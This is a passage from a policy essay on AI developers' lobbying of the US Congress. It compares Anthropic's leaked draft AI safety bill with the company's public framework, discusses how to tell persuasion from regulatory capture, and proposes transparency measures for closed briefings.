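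There is little evidence that the June meetings changed policy. They came too late to influence the order creating a voluntary process, which Trump signed on June 2, the day before Altman was due to meet the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. OpenAI could have influenced the order through earlier contacts.

OpenAI's public position shifted after the Hugging Face breach. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had not endorsed before. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities, but he still pointed to the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, so OpenAI had not accepted mandatory approval.

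### Anthropic's confidential draft bill

Anthropic went further and drafted legislation. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's article, which cited three unnamed people and did not identify the lawmakers who received the draft.

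An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026). Comparing the two documents shows this was only partly true.

| Subject | Public framework, June | Confidential draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications of evaluators | Develop standards and explore licensing | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
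| Payment of evaluators | Explore government or pooled funding | Developers may pay, if payment does not depend on the result |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including direct agency action or a lawsuit | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Override them only if federal law matches or exceeds the framework's strongest measures | Override some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
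| Later changes | An agency reviews the criteria for covered developers yearly and may make rules | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

The draft's approach to court enforcement was consistent with the framework, which had listed it as one possible safeguard. The provisions on evaluators and state laws departed further from the framework. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found the draft much weaker. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

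The court procedure also favored developers. To block a model, the department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in SB 53. The Hugging Face breach did not come close to those thresholds. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

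Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, since officials had shut off its models in June without going to court. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety. The draft would bar any other agency from suspending a model, apparently to prevent a repeat. A fair judicial process would protect Anthropic's competitors too, but it does not require letting evaluators certify themselves or barring the department from ever setting standards for them.

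Hashim also found improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including stronger provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the promise on October 20, four days after Politico published the draft.

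Congressional offices and lobbyists often exchange drafts privately, and a bill becomes public when a member introduces it. Critics would therefore have seen the text eventually, but possibly much later, after sponsors had publicly committed to the main provisions. The draft was also the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff described, because it could save an ally's staff weeks of work.

Anthropic may have affected another bill. In late October, Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with the company had put on hold a deal between senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. If correct, this suggests considerable influence, but it is unclear from the brief item whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

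### Telling persuasion from capture

Whether a briefing counts as regulatory capture depends on the definition. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, under which special interests capture policy whenever they affect what the state does. By that standard, a developer that correctly warned senators about a dangerous model and got them to act would have captured them. A narrower definition counts only influence that steers rules towards the industry's interests at the public's expense, but applying it requires some idea of what a well-informed legislator would have done without the lobbying.

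Developers can reply that they have knowledge legislators need, and that some of their proposals would bind the companies that wrote them. Anthropic would not have proposed its June framework if it wanted only to escape regulation. The framework would require the company to test its models, publish the results, and pay outside evaluators or help fund them. Fines would rise with the company's global revenue. The framework would also prohibit materially misleading statements about required disclosures, which would make some selective disclosure illegal.

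A large company can benefit from proposing rules that bind it, because it can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a small company can. Fudan University researchers argue that Anthropic's chief executive, in an essay published alongside the company's framework, also presented early compliance to investors as an advantage. The framework would exempt companies with little revenue and modest research budgets, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wants to keep out start-ups. But as Khan noted about OpenAI's similar plan, a start-up would face the cost just as it was about to catch up with the leaders.

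Similar wording is weak evidence of capture. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator, and that the plan resembled one Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just proposed. Bessent may have adopted Hassabis's idea, Hassabis may have responded to what officials were already considering, or the two may have reached the idea separately.

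Better evidence would come from how legislators and developers behave:

- A persuaded legislator can explain the argument to critics and changes position if the evidence turns out to be wrong. A captured one keeps the position and looks for a new reason.
- A developer engaged in ordinary persuasion says much the same in private as in public, apart from dangerous details.
- Persuasion can survive a reply from someone who has seen the same evidence and has different interests.
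- Under capture, officials repeatedly side with the developer on questions where its interests and the public's diverge, such as who pays the evaluators.

By these tests, Altman's June campaign looks like ordinary lobbying. OpenAI published its proposal, critics answered it in detail, and Congress passed nothing. Anthropic's draft is more troubling, because the private text was more favorable to the company than the public framework it supposedly represented. But no legislator is known to have adopted the draft, so it is at most an attempt at capture. The closed process for the White House testing framework is more concerning, because officials let several developers comment on the framework and then refused to show it to the public.

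### Which remedies close which gaps

Rival briefers help legislators interpret what they have heard, for example by pointing out that a test was easy or that older models could also pass it. But a rival developer may share the first developer's interests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, yet either might oppose a rule that delayed every release, so legislators who heard from both might not hear the case for it. Legislators also need a briefer who gains nothing from lax rules, such as an academic or a nonprofit tester. That person can't reveal results they haven't seen, so the developer would have to give them access before the session.

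With their own technical staff, legislators could test developers' claims instead of choosing between experts. Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment for this work until it defunded the office in 1995. A few engineers working for Congress could read test logs, choose tasks for a demonstration and help draft bills for members who disagree with the industry. They would need security clearances for classified sessions, and committees would have to let them attend.

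Recruiting them would be difficult, because developers pay more and employ most of the people with the right experience. Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods for people who move between developers and CAISI, and congressional staff would need the same. Funding CAISI would help too. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy experts, a House draft from June would have given CAISI $100 million a year. But CAISI belongs to the executive branch, which can tell it to stop publishing, as happened in 2026.

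Attendance logs would show who gets access. A public entry with the date, participants and general subject would add a lot to lobbying reports that say only "U.S. Senate". Researchers could compare how often senators meet developers, start-ups and critics, and check whether new bills follow the meetings. A log would not record what anyone said, so it could not expose selective disclosure. It could identify an employee who came to report wrongdoing, so committees would have to leave such visits out.

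**Minutes** would preserve what developers claimed. They are most useful when legislators cannot verify a statement at the time, because a developer has a reason to be careful if it expects someone to compare its words with later events. The FDA's experience shows that minutes must also cover informal contacts. Minutes can reveal omissions only if they record the questions a developer declined to answer as well as its answers, and even then they can't reveal an omission that no one asked about.

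Unclassified summaries would let people who did not attend a briefing respond to it. One approved sentence could have prevented most of the public confusion over the NSA's tests of Mythos. Committee staff should write the summary, and the agency or company should be able to request cuts but not rewrite the conclusions. Otherwise, the briefer could omit the same facts from both the briefing and the summary. Staff should also publish the number of cuts and the general reason for each.

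None of these measures would reliably reveal a test that a developer ran and never mentioned. To find such tests, a committee could ask the developer for a signed list of all relevant tests, including failed and unfinished ones, before agreeing to a session. It could declare the session part of an authorized review, so that a knowingly false list might be a crime. A new law could require particular tests, so that developers couldn't avoid bad results by choosing not to test.

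Developers might respond to such conditions by offering fewer briefings, and members without subpoena power would have to decide whether a one-sided briefing was better than none. The simplest measures, such as a log entry and a page of minutes, take little time and are unlikely to drive many companies away. If a developer refused to meet because of them, the senator would have reason to suspect that it doubts its claims will hold up.
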